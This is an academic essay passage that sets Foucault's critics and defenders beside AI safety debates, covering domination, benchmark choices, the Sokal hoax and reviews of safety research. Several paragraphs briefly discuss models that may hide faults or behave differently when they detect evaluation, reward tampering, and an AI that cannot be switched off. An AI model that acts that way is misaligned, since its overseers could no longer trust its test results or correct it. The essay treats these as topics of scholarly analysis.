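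Habermas (1986), in *The Genealogical Writing of History*, repeated Fraser's question and accused Foucault of "crypto-normativism", or relying on unstated values while claiming only to describe. He also rejected a possible defence based on Foucault's siding with people whose knowledge experts dismiss, such as patients and prisoners. Habermas replied that, on Foucault's own theory, if these people won, they would only set up a new hierarchy of knowledge with no better claim to truth. A critic who wants welfare claimants to help design a fraud detector can give a simpler answer, that claimants know things the designers don't, such as which payslips people keep. But that answer treats the claimants' knowledge as true, not merely as useful in a struggle for power.

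Freyenhagen (2026), one of Foucault's defenders, argues in *A minimum of domination* that Foucault stated his standard openly in a January 1984 interview, when he said that people should play games of power "with a minimum of domination". On this reading, power is not bad in itself, but it becomes domination as a relationship grows so fixed that the weaker party can hardly resist or reverse it. A student can contest a mark or complain about a professor, whereas a nineteenth-century wife could deceive or refuse her husband but could not reverse their positions. People can also make a relationship more rigid by believing that it cannot change, and Freyenhagen thinks this is where a critic's writing can help most.

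This standard is useful for judging AI. If one landlord uses a program to screen tenants, an applicant it rejects can try another landlord. If every landlord in the city uses the same program and none of them hears appeals, she is much closer to being dominated, even though the program is no less accurate. An AI system that nobody could switch off would be worse than either, so a Foucauldian has their own reason to care about loss of control.

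Fraser could still ask why it matters so much that people can reverse a relationship. Patients under anaesthetic can't resist their surgeon, and most would not want to. Freyenhagen accepts that domination is sometimes the lesser evil, for example when someone has to restrain a man to prevent a rape, but judging this requires some way of comparing evils. He seems right to deny that a critic must first supply a philosophical foundation, since people can sensibly oppose torture without a theory of why pain is bad. But they need a way to decide hard cases, and "a minimum of domination" gives them only a start.

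Lorenzini (2022) defends Foucault on other grounds in *On possibilising genealogy*. He says that Fraser and Habermas treat genealogy only as a way of unmasking, when it also opens up possibilities and so has a normative force of its own. Learning that welfare offices once managed without risk scores certainly makes it easier to demand an office without them. But surgeons once managed without anaesthetics, so a critic still needs a reason for wanting the change.

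### Interests, metrics and a hoax

Habermas also made his charge of self-contradiction against the idea that claims to truth are only effects of power. Few critics of AI go that far. More often, they explain a claim by the interests of whoever makes it, and their opponents object that no evidence could refute such explanations. For example, a critic can say that a company is advertising its model's power when it publishes an alarming test result and hiding a danger when it keeps the result private. Neither choice supports the critic's theory if the theory predicts both equally well.

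Some explanations by interest do work like this, but others can be proved wrong. Someone who predicts that large companies will seek rules that burden their smaller rivals would be wrong if the companies asked for rules that cost only themselves. Safety researchers can also reason in a way that no result could contradict. They may treat a model that fails a safety test as dangerous, while Navaie warns that a model that passes may be hiding its faults, so passing may itself be evidence of deception. The suspicion is reasonable, because models can behave differently when they detect an evaluation. But a researcher who holds it should say in advance what would count against it. For example, a deceptive model ought to behave worse when it has good reason to think nobody is watching, and researchers can test that.

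Critics charge in turn that supposedly neutral numbers conceal somebody's choices. Suppose testers send a model 1,000 requests they consider harmful. The model refuses 940 and answers the other 60, all of which ask how to check street drugs for contamination, so it scores 94 per cent for safety. Other testers, who think such advice saves lives, would remove those 60 requests, and the same model would score 100 per cent. Someone who sees only the percentage cannot tell which view of drug use she is accepting. Roytburg and Miller observe that safety researchers often use benchmarks as proxies for moral criteria. Roytburg and Miller's own figure of 83.1 per cent also depends on which words they assigned to which field.

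A score that depends on the testers' choices can still be useful. If the model had explained how to poison a water supply when asked, hardly anyone would have removed that request from the test. Testers who publish their questions also let readers recalculate the score according to their own values, although developers may then train on the questions, as with other benchmarks.

Many scientists distrust postmodern theory because of a hoax. In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published an article in *Social Text*, an American journal of cultural studies, suggesting that physical reality was a social and linguistic construct. He had combined genuine quotations from well-known theorists with deliberate nonsense about physics, and he soon revealed the hoax. The editors had not asked a physicist to review the article. The affair showed that they would print bad physics from a scientist who seemed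 to be on their side, but it did not show that the whole field was empty, and Sokal himself warned against concluding too much from it. Similarly, a computer science conference in 2005 accepted a meaningless paper that three MIT students had generated with a program.

Sokal made a stronger case in a 1997 book with the physicist Jean Bricmont. They went through passages in which Baudrillard, Deleuze, Guattari and others misused mathematics and physics. Lyotard's use of Gödel's theorem has the same fault. Such mistakes are good reason to ignore what these writers said about mathematics, but they have little bearing on Foucault's account of hospital rounds, which a historian would check in the archives.

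### Attempts at translation

Some researchers have tried to restate one side's concerns in terms that the other can use. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) worried that people who doubt predictions of extinction might resist safety measures of any kind. They searched two academic databases for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from eleven influential papers to find more. They screened 2,783 papers, kept 383 and sorted them by eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled photographs that make a classifier less accurate. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including systems that tamper with their own rewards, and contained the few papers on extinction. They concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of the safety engineering used for aircraft and power stations.

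Part of this result comes from how Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched. "Robust" is the usual word for a classifier that copes with noise, but a good deal of the discussion of extinction takes place on web forums and in preprints. They left out the forums and most of the preprints. They acknowledge these gaps. They also stopped searching in November 2023, so the review contains very little about today's agents.

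Their translation keeps the goal that engineers and most critics share, systems that work as promised, but leaves out a concern from each side. Researchers who fear extinction think that a capable system, unlike an aircraft wing, might work against the people who built it. Critics of welfare scoring may find a reliable fraud detector more worrying than a faulty one.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh leave "sociotechnical AI safety" as an open question. Researchers who take this approach study a model together with the people and institutions around it. In the asylum example, they would test the agent and also find out whether applicants have lawyers and how often officials overrule its recommendations. This keeps much of the critics' interest in institutions. But a team hired by a government to make the interviews safer will find it awkward to report, as some critics would, that a machine should not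 conduct them at all.

Navaie proposes eight principles for alignment research, including registering hypotheses in advance, disclosing funding, and commissioning at least one independent team to attack any major safety claim. He applied part of the proposal to ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. Only one person judged the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share with such a check could plausibly be as high as 27.8 per cent.

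He describes the research record as "shaped by incentive structures", a phrase that would fit in the critics' work, and he wants affected communities to be able to contest it. His principles would give critics better evidence, especially about who funded what. They would not settle the critics' main objection, because an independent team would not have to consider whether the asylum agent's instructions are just in order to confirm that it always follows them.

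Roytburg and Miller suggest a shared benchmark that a model would pass only if it both resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards and met a standard of fairness between social groups, so developers could not trade one for the other unnoticed. The benchmark would reduce the critics' idea of justice to what a program can calculate. But engineers complain that calls for "justice" are too vague to build into a model, and a fairness score at least gives them a specific target.

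Rationalist bloggers have tried to put similar ideas into plain English. Their simulacrum levels leave out Baudrillard's theory of society, but they have done better with "legibility", a term from *Seeing Like a State* (1998) by James C. Scott, a political scientist and anthropologist who was not a postmodernist. Scott described how governments introduced surnames, standard measures and land registers so that officials could tax and conscript people they had never met. His account covers much of what Foucault wrote about files and examinations, and it yields the testable prediction that plans based on simplified records will tend to fail where the records omit something important.

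An audit captures less of Foucault's claim that people come to understand themselves through the categories in the files. An asylum seeker may rehearse a consistent account of her life for the agent until she remembers it that way, and an auditor would then find that her file matched her testimony.
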